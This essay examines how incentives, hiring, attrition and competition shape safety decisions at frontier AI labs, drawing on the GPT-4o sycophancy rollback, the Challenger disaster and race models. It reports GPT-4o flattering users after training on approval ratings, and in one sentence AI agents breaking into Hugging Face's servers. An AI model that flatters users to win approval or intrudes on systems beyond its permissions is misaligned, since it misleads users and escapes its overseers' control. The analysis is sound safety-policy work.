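A bonus for measured work can also help unmeasured work if doing one makes the other easier. For example, engineers who make a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. When the two kinds of work compete, a company can weaken the rewards for measured work or give each kind to different people. Holmström and Milgrom show that dividing the work can be efficient, with strong incentives for people whose work is easy to measure and weak ones for the others. This is an argument for a separate safety team. But if product teams still have to act on the safety team's findings, they must take time from the work that earns them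 promotion, so they still have an incentive to neglect those findings.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, some of whom relied on it for deeply personal advice.

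Training was part of the cause. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

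The review before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off. They had no test result to support this, because none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

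Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. But nobody had turned that section into a test that could stop a release.

This is good evidence that a company can give numbers more weight than experienced people's judgment, even on something it has said it cares about. It is weaker evidence that money influenced the decision. The account is OpenAI's own, and it does not say that anybody's pay depended on the thumbs-up ratings or that a revenue target played a part. The warning was also vague. Some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about flattery, and a company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off to someone would release very little.

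OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. If it keeps that promise, it will have given unmeasured work more weight, much as Holmström and Milgrom would recommend. The mistake was unusually easy to correct. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Millions of people could see the fault, and restoring the old version undid most of it. If a model had helped someone make a weapon, OpenAI might not have found out in time, and restoring the old version would not have helped.

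### Pressure on the people who assess the risk

The people who decide whether a danger exists usually know what their company will have to give up if they find one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named levels of dangerous ability and the precautions the company would need once a model reached them. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on this one. His essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes the policy's effects from inside the company and defends a revision that removed the implied promise to pause even if other labs did not.

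The next thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. People at Anthropic generally understood that once a model crossed them, the company would have to protect it from theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in the time available except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He also thought it would do the public little good, because he expected other companies to carry on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the precautions were on track, but he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

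Such pressure can affect a safety assessment even if nobody lies, because the evidence is often ambiguous. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections for a model because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence is this unclear, a careful person can defend either answer. An assessor under pressure might ask for one more test before calling a model dangerous but not before calling it safe. Each decision could be defensible on its own, but together they could bias her towards finding models safe.

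The May 2025 decision is also evidence that the company doesn't always find what suits it. When in doubt, Anthropic chose caution, even though the precautions took a lot of work across many departments. Those precautions were achievable, however, whereas Karnofsky thought the next set were not. The pressure on assessors seems to grow with the burden an unwelcome finding would place on the company.

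Karnofsky's solution is to avoid excessive self-imposed penalties for reaching a particular conclusion, which he argues would make it easier for people to write honestly about risk. This is plausible, but a finding that places no burden on the company may not change what it does. The alternative is to keep the penalty and have someone with less at stake make the judgment. Anthropic's new policy goes some way in this direction by moving towards external review, which Karnofsky calls experimental.

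His testimony deserves some weight because it is unflattering to his employer. But he led the revision, and the pressure he describes is one of his main arguments for it. His statement that the company made no unreasonable decisions is harder to assess, since people can fail to notice that their standards have changed.

### Normalization of deviance at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. The sociologist Diane Vaughan made a long study of the records of NASA, the US space agency, and found that its managers had followed the rules, contrary to the usual explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the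 Social Control of Organizations* (1998), which summarises the study, she calls the disaster a result of "mistake, not misconduct".

Her explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat departures from what it expected as normal. NASA's engineers had not predicted any damage to the boosters. When they found some after a flight, they treated it as an increased risk, looked for the cause, fixed it, and concluded from tests and calculations that the remaining risk was acceptable. They then used that conclusion as the standard for judging the next damage they found. One of their fixes was a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The shuttle kept returning, so the fixes seemed to work. Most flights came back with undamaged boosters, and when damage did appear, it seemed to have a different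 local cause each time, so no single flight gave the engineers a strong reason to reconsider the risk.

Two features of NASA kept this belief in place. Engineers and managers had absorbed the agency's concern with cost and schedule so thoroughly that it influenced what seemed reasonable to them before they weighed anything up. Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's ordinary divisions keep people from knowing what others are doing. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and although NASA held a demanding review before every flight, the reviewers depended on each team's account of its own parts and could challenge only what the team presented. Leogao describes a milder version at OpenAI. He thinks that deliberate secrecy between teams matters little there, but that teams in a growing company stop talking to one another unless someone works to prevent it.

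On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting because of the cold. Thirty-four people in three places discussed it by telephone. NASA's managers found errors in the engineers' hastily prepared charts and challenged them harshly. The contractor's managers left the call to confer, overruled their own engineers, and came back with a recommendation to launch. People at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had been expecting the launch to be stopped. The objectors couldn't tell how much support they had, like the engineer who doesn't know whether three colleagues would refuse with her.

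After the disaster, two investigators who were not engineers compared all the previous flights and found a clear relationship between low temperatures and damage. The contractor's engineers had the data but had not made this comparison. Vaughan argues that in such unfamiliar conditions, the experts' observations and intuition should have been enough to justify a delay. But NASA expected those who wanted a delay to prove their case with numbers. OpenAI's testers were at the same disadvantage when they said GPT-4o felt slightly off.

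Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that the word "mistake" hides a series of choices and the people who made them. Many of his examples come from Vaughan's own book, where she writes that top officials "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system. NASA had also bought the booster joint whose engineering ranked lowest of the four designs offered. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, pointed out that the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign of failure, not of a safety margin. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman estimated about 1 in 100 from past performance. Nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. Allinson does not think the managers can excuse themselves by saying they followed the rules, because senior officials later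 testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had heard about the objections.

Vaughan and Allinson disagree more about who was responsible than about what happened. Vaughan's account is convincing for the engineers who examined the boosters after each flight and gradually reassured themselves. It is less convincing for the officials who cut the safety budget, because they were not interpreting ambiguous damage and could have chosen differently. Both accounts can be true if those officials knowingly created the conditions in which the engineers made an honest mistake. By the same reasoning, a frontier lab's executives can still be at fault for the deadlines and testing budget they set, even if its risk assessors are sincere.

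Karnofsky noticed the pressure he was under, which most of NASA's engineers seem not to have done, and people who notice pressure are better able to resist it. But before January 1986, those engineers would also have said that they had made no unreasonable calls. An outsider could check Anthropic's judgments more reliably by comparing the thresholds it wrote down before testing with those it applied afterwards, and by examining its test results without knowing which answer the company needed.

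## Who joins, who leaves, and what power safety staff have

### Selective hiring

An assessor who doubts her own judgment can ask her colleagues, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if the company chose them partly for their beliefs, or if people with different beliefs never applied.

Suppose a frontier lab's next model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five equally clever and careful applicants study the evidence and estimate the chance at 2, 5, 10, 15 and 18%, which averages to the correct 10%. Only people who put the risk below 6% are willing to build the model, so the first two join and the other three find other work. The lab's staff then sincerely believe, on average, that the risk is 3.5%.

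This can happen without anyone planning it, because interviewers may like enthusiasm or worried applicants may rule themselves out. Kovařík adds in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that a company could end up with people who are shy about speaking up, or whose circumstances make them compliant.

Averaging several people's estimates usually reduces error, because some guess too high and others too low. In this lab, the people who guessed too high never joined, so a new employee who asks around will hear only reassurance. She would learn more from someone who turned the job down. The size of the distortion depends on how much informed people disagree. If all five applicants had put the risk between 9 and 11%, none would have joined, and the company would have had to change its plans or pay enough to overcome their reluctance. Estimates of extinction risk from AI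 vary widely, so selection could have a large effect.

The example doesn't fit Anthropic well, since some of its senior researchers think the risk is high and work there anyway, believing that the company reduces it. But selection can distort that belief too. Suppose a lab has no effect on the risk, and five people estimate its effect at +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4 percentage points. If only the two who think it lowers the risk join, the staff will believe, on average, that their lab lowers the risk by 3 points. One reader of Kovařík's post found it worrying that people in so many AI companies think theirs would use its power better than whoever replaced it. If the staff of two rival companies each think their own is more responsible, at least one group is wrong.

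This kind of explanation can be hard to disprove. Another contributor to the discussion warned that if a study found no bias in a company's hiring, a critic could always reply that the real mechanism was more indirect. A direct test would be to ask applicants for their estimates in confidence, then compare the estimates of those who joined with the estimates of those who declined an offer.

### Exit and voice

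Selection continues after people join. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or object from inside, which he called voice. He noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they would also have complained most effectively. His example was Nigeria's railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. Its most demanding customers switched to trucks, so it lost its loudest critics, and its managers did not much mind losing the revenue.

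Suppose the lab had hired all five applicants and put the next training run to a vote. Three of them think the risk is above 6%, so they reject it by three to two. The two most worried then resign, and the remaining three approve it by two to one, although nobody has changed their mind. The employee who correctly estimates the risk at 10% is now in the minority. If she resigns too, the lab is left with the same two people it would have hired selectively.

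Exit can also strengthen voice. Managers pay more attention to someone who might leave and would be hard to replace, and a warning is more credible from a person who gave up a job to make it. Coxon's resignation led several of his colleagues to speak up. Exit weakens voice most when people leave quietly, one at a time, and the company easily replaces them.

Hirschman also explained why the most worried employees might stay. A dissatisfied customer can switch brands and forget about the old one, but a researcher who resigns still has to live with whatever her former employer builds. If she thinks the company would be more reckless without her, she has a reason to stay. That reason gets stronger as the company gets worse, so if she followed it consistently, she would stay whatever the company did. Hirschman's example was the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and did not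 resign. Their superiors gave them an accepted role as doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount.

### Leo Gao's account of OpenAI

Leo Gao, the OpenAI employee who answered Kovařík's post, thinks selective hiring is "very real" at his company. Many people who worry about extinction refuse to join. Those who join and care a lot often become very stressed, which he thinks is a large part of why they leave. He guesses that the vast majority of his colleagues don't see extinction as a serious prospect, and that perhaps most don't truly take artificial general intelligence seriously either.

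A reader called this insane, given what the heads of the labs say in public, and asked whether some taboo stopped colleagues from discussing it. Gao didn't think a taboo was needed to explain the silence. For most people a job is just a job, he said, and the average Amazon employee has no strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. Newcomers from Google or Amazon found one another and kept their old habits, forming what he called "little googletowns and amazontowns". Another reader objected that OpenAI had not started out like this. If worried people avoid a company, and those already inside feel sidelined, the company has in effect filtered them out.

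Growth alone can cause much of what that reader describes. If a company doubles every year for three years, at most one employee in eight was there at the beginning, even if nobody leaves. Obsolete's *End of an Era* puts OpenAI's staff at 770 in November 2023 and about 1,700 a year later. A former employee has estimated that about 30 people there once worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI, and that about 16 of them remained by August 2024. Thirty people are 4% of 770. If all 30 had stayed, they would have been less than 2% of 1,700, and the 16 who remained are about 1%. On these rough figures, which leave out any new safety hires, growth reduced the group's share of staff slightly more than resignations did.

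Gao's account of resources is also less one-sided than the critics'. He wrote that abstract research with no obvious use is hard to do at OpenAI, and that this has held back work on capabilities as well as alignment. A safety researcher who can't get support for a speculative idea may therefore be in the same position as colleagues in other areas. Gao suspects that some of the hostility to safety work comes from a wider dislike of excessive caution in society, with which he has some sympathy.

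One employee wrote these guesses before the public warnings of 2026, which may have changed opinions inside the company. If he was right at the time, most of OpenAI's staff had hardly thought about the danger, rather than weighing it and accepting it. A lab of such people could still be mostly trustworthy, but their good character would not protect anyone until they were told the facts.

### The Superalignment team

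OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the computing power researchers need to train and test models). *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to that.

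OpenAI set a computing budget for each group every quarter, and groups could ask for more between budgets. Kahn's sources said the company gave Superalignment far less than the promised share in the quarterly budget and routinely rejected its requests for more. The team still produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it had to drop more ambitious ideas.

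Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the team's two leaders, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. Without him, nobody on the team had enough standing to win an argument about chips. One source said instead that the shortage had existed from the start. On either account, a public promise was not enough to secure the chips, and the team depended on one executive's personal influence.

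The promise was also vague. One source said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI could probably argue that a small first-year budget fit the third reading. It would be useful to know how often OpenAI rejected other teams' requests, since every group at a frontier lab wants more chips than it has. The company did not answer Kahn's questions.

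Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), he had disagreed for quite some time with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. Sutskever, by contrast, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. The company disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work should concentrate on rigorous testing of the models in development. Their reply suggests a disagreement about method. Someone who thinks researchers can't learn much about superintelligence before it exists could close such a team and still care about safety.

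Lawfare argued that the resignations were informative because the two men were giving up perhaps their best chance to work on what they considered the most important problem. It considered innocent explanations, such as that OpenAI had already solved the problem or would never build anything dangerous, and found them implausible. But Leike soon took a leadership post at Anthropic (*The Breaking Point*, 2025) and could continue the same research there, so he gave up less than this argument suggests. His departure is good evidence that he thought Anthropic was a better place for that research, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had abandoned it.

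### Departures and closed teams after May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, gave the estimate that its safety staff had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures were not coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up". John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, was among those who left. Kokotajlo said that people focused on long-term risks were "increasingly marginalized" and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. He also said that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so some of its projects continued after the team ended.

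In October 2024, OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, and the company moved his staff to other groups, Fortune (2024) reported. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had described this pattern a few months earlier. A technology company sets up an idealistic team, its executives lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and the team's funding runs out. When team members complain in public, the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer traced the whistleblower Frances Haugen's break with Meta to this process and described Google's firing of Timnit Gebru from its AI ethics team as a variant, though neither dispute concerned extinction.

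Spreading safety staff through a company can be sensible because it puts them beside the people whose work they need to influence. It can also leave them working for managers who are judged on something else. Holmström and Milgrom's argument about measured and unmeasured work suggests that this problem will often outweigh the benefit unless the new managers get credit for safety too. OpenAI could have answered the suspicion by reporting what the 25 members of Superalignment were working on a year later.

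People have continued to leave, for various reasons. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had achieved what he wanted there and was proud of his work, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He attributed that peril to several connected crises, including AI, and planned to study poetry. His remark about how hard it was to let values govern actions suggests frustration, but he did not describe Anthropic overruling him, and his letter was less of an accusation than the headlines made it seem. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that a company that sold advertising based on people's private confessions could learn to manipulate them.

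David Robinson's complaint in October 2026 was broader. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company rushed from launch to launch with too little room for care, and that AI firms needed the rigour of nuclear plants (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). He told National Public Radio that the "culture is broken" (Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)). Robinson said OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models do. The company replied that it keeps strengthening its safety measures. Robinson also described himself as one of its longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's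 *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). When most employees have been there for less than three and a half years, a safety employee's resignation is not by itself unusual.

The same month, New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarises their reasons in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why are top AI researchers starting to desert their companies?"). Some feared losing control of the technology, others objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment better from outside. According to the newsletter, most had known about the dangers when they joined but had since lost trust in the people in charge. Employees described leaders who listened carefully and promised changes but didn't make them.

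### The non-disparagement terms

Public complaints before mid-2024 may understate employees' concerns because of the agreements OpenAI asked people to sign when they left. A clause in these agreements let the company take back shares an employee had already earned if she criticised it publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees had heard that they would also lose the shares if they refused to sign. Several of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their shares, their jobs or both.

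The news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He promised to correct the paperwork and invited worried former employees to contact him. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

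A threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, so while the terms applied, a former employee's silence was poor evidence that she had been happy. Even after the company withdrew the terms, people were not free to discuss everything. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter arguing that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both are channels inside the company, so they help only if someone there is prepared to act, a gap that whistleblower laws try to fill.

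### The dismissals of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Aschenbrenner gave a different account in a podcast interview, saying he had written a memo about weaknesses in the company's security and had refused to sign the letter demanding that the board resign. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, found this account damning if it was true and complete, but warned that it was only one side. More than a week later, OpenAI had not publicly answered it. Gao doubted that Aschenbrenner's beliefs explained the dismissal, because he thought others at OpenAI had acted on similar beliefs to the same extent and kept their jobs.

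The most serious case came after Gao described dismissals as rare. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

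The researchers denied mishandling anything. Korbak said that talking to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, was his job, and that the company had told him only that the problem was how he communicated with it. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in a published letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

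Both sides could be describing the same conduct. A researcher who works with outside investigators has to decide what they need to see, and if the researcher shares a lot, the company can regard it as a leak. To judge the case, an outsider would need information that isn't public: what the three shared, what the policy said about it, and whether OpenAI had treated people who shared commercial information the same way.

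Firing safety researchers can make their remaining colleagues afraid to speak, whether or not the firing was justified. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI talked about their firing had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A colleague who can't see the evidence knows only that three people whose work involved outside scrutiny have gone. If she can't tell which conversation got them fired, it is safer to have fewer conversations. A company with good reason to fire someone therefore has a reason to explain the decision to its own staff in detail, even if it can't do so in public.

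### Retention at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employees are unusually willing to talk. Two sets of figures on staff in general allow a wider comparison. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million professionals, measured how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with their employer two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The data company Zeki counted how many researchers and advanced engineers each lab hired for every one who left, and Fortune (2026) published the results.

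| Company | Staff remaining after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Google DeepMind comes second on one measure and last on the other. Zeki's figure for DeepMind is from the third quarter of 2026, while the others are from 2025. Zeki's ratio also depends heavily on growth, so Anthropic's 22 mainly reflects how fast it was hiring. If two labs of 1,000 people each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 200 while the other hires 2,200, their ratios are 2 and 22 even though the same share of staff left.

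Anthropic's retention rate is more informative but has several possible explanations. Staff may stay because they trust the company. They may also stay because their shares were rising quickly in value and would be easier to sell after a stock market listing. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the other way. SignalFire's researchers thought this was partly to be expected when a fashionable start-up competes with a larger, older lab.

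Former DeepMind employees have given reasons for leaving that have little to do with catastrophe. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* cites some who felt that Google's focus on its Gemini products had pushed aside open-ended science, and it mentions tighter rules on publishing commercially sensitive research. Those rules could also affect safety researchers, whose findings protect the public better if other labs can read them. None of xAI's 11 co-founders remained by April 2026, according to TensorFeed, but its count doesn't include their reasons for leaving or cover safety staff.

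When worried people move between labs, some labs end up with more of them than others. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to summer 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic. Several former OpenAI staff had also moved there before one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives announced in July that they would leave (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). These moves give Anthropic more people who will object to a dangerous plan and leave OpenAI with fewer. That may be useful if the more careful lab is ahead and others copy it, but it does not restrain the lab that the objectors left.

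### Safety staff who stayed and had influence

Some employees who worry about AI have considerable power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge executives and often get their way. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after researchers at OpenAI criticised it. Employees said they had also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California.

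OpenAI's spokesperson credited what the company was seeing in its own technology, and Curi's sources say executives were also adapting to a political backlash. These causes are hard to separate. The best evidence for the researchers' influence comes from a source close to the US administration who resented it and had no reason to flatter them. The source complained that they had "neutered" the company.

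Researchers have this influence because few people can do their work, and some labs have offered the best of them pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But companies compete for these researchers because they make models more capable. A specialist in writing safety reports or assessing risks is easier to replace and so has less bargaining power. The most effective advocate for caution inside a lab may therefore be a leading capabilities researcher who is worried about the risks.

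People with safety jobs at Anthropic hold senior positions and keep them after criticising the company. According to Curi, several colleagues who had publicly supported Coxon, including some team leaders, were still there in October, so the company doesn't seem to punish people for raising concerns. Labs have also stopped releases for safety reasons, which safety staff probably couldn't have achieved without some authority.

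However, a company can tolerate criticism from its safety staff without acting on it. Like the officials who doubted the Vietnam War, a researcher may be free to say that her company has no plan for superintelligence, only to find that everyone agrees and the training run still starts on schedule. Success in lobbying policy also doesn't imply success in decisions about models. Better evidence of power would be a case where safety staff's objections changed a decision and the company gave up something significant as a result.

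### Sidelining or ordinary turnover

Publicly explained resignations are a biased sample. People who leave for a better salary or a shorter commute seldom write essays about it, and journalists rarely cover them when they do. Others leave because they are worried but keep quiet to protect their shares or friendships. The essays also don't show how many equally worried colleagues are content to stay. Public resignations can therefore show that some safety staff felt sidelined, but not that most did or that safety staff left faster than other employees.

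SignalFire's figure gives a rough baseline. If OpenAI kept 67% of its staff over two years, it lost about 18% a year. A group of 30 would then lose five or six people in a year, and anything from two to nine would be unremarkable. Kokotajlo's estimate implies about 14 losses in less than a year, far more than chance would produce if people decided independently. But their decisions were linked. When a team's leaders resign and the company breaks up the team, many of its members will reconsider their jobs at once, and the same might happen to a team that designs chips. A fair comparison would compare safety staff with researchers hired at the same time, with similar pay, whose teams had also lost their leaders.

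Other records would help separate the two explanations. One contributor to the discussion of Kovařík's post asked how many employees who had voiced a serious disagreement were still on the same team two years later, and how many were still at the company. If objectors leave much sooner than colleagues who do the same work and never objected, ordinary turnover can't explain the difference. Comparing the share of computing requests that a lab grants to safety teams with the share it grants to other teams would show whether Superalignment's shortage was unusual. It would also help to know whether the company replaced the people who left with others of equal seniority, and whether those who left took better jobs or just wanted to leave. The labs already have most of this information and could publish the totals without naming anyone.

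## How competition between companies reduces caution

Even a lab that kept all its safety-minded staff and listened to them would still have competitors. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how competition affects a developer's caution. In most of these models competition reduces caution, but they differ on how much, and on whether AI development is the kind of contest in which developers benefit from hurrying.

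### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

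A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could raise its payoff by changing only its own choice.

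Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If all of them choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating a rival instead of losing to it is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

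s = µ/(en)

and if the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because when teams differ widely in skill, skimping on precautions seldom changes who wins.

Now suppose every team knows everyone's capability. Two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and enmity is 1. The weaker team can overtake the stronger one by setting its safety more than 0.3 below its rival's. It will do so if that leaves it any chance of success, because losing is worth nothing to it. To make overtaking pointless, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3. The stronger team still wins, as it would have if both had been careful, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

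When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the probability of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities teams could randomly receive, is as follows.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity or doubling µ lowers the five-team figures to between 20% and 45%. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, a weak, reckless team is unlikely to beat a large field.

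*Information in Risky Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, weakens the finding that knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous. That finding assumes the team with the higher score always wins. Research involves luck, so the paper adds a measure of how decisive a small lead is. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a team's chances too little to justify the risk, and every team is careful whatever it knows. Publishing capabilities is the most dangerous option only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, publishing is safer than keeping capabilities private, because a team that can see its rivals won't wrongly conclude that it is behind.

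Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Teams that are behind then become more careful, since their precautions matter even if they lose. But each team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises.

### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, the firms keep racing even though each expects to lose, on average, if artificial general intelligence arrives.

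Dziuda explained why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm that drops out would suffer as much from a catastrophe as one that stays in, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Coxon attributed a similar position to his colleagues at Anthropic, except that they say they want to keep the prize from somebody worse. Dziuda's argument also explains how executives can sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that slowed every firm would leave them better off, whereas slowing down alone might not.

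Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify this effect. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time, so each extra month of delay reduces the danger somewhat. A lab accepts that delay only if the reduction makes up for what the lab loses by arriving later.

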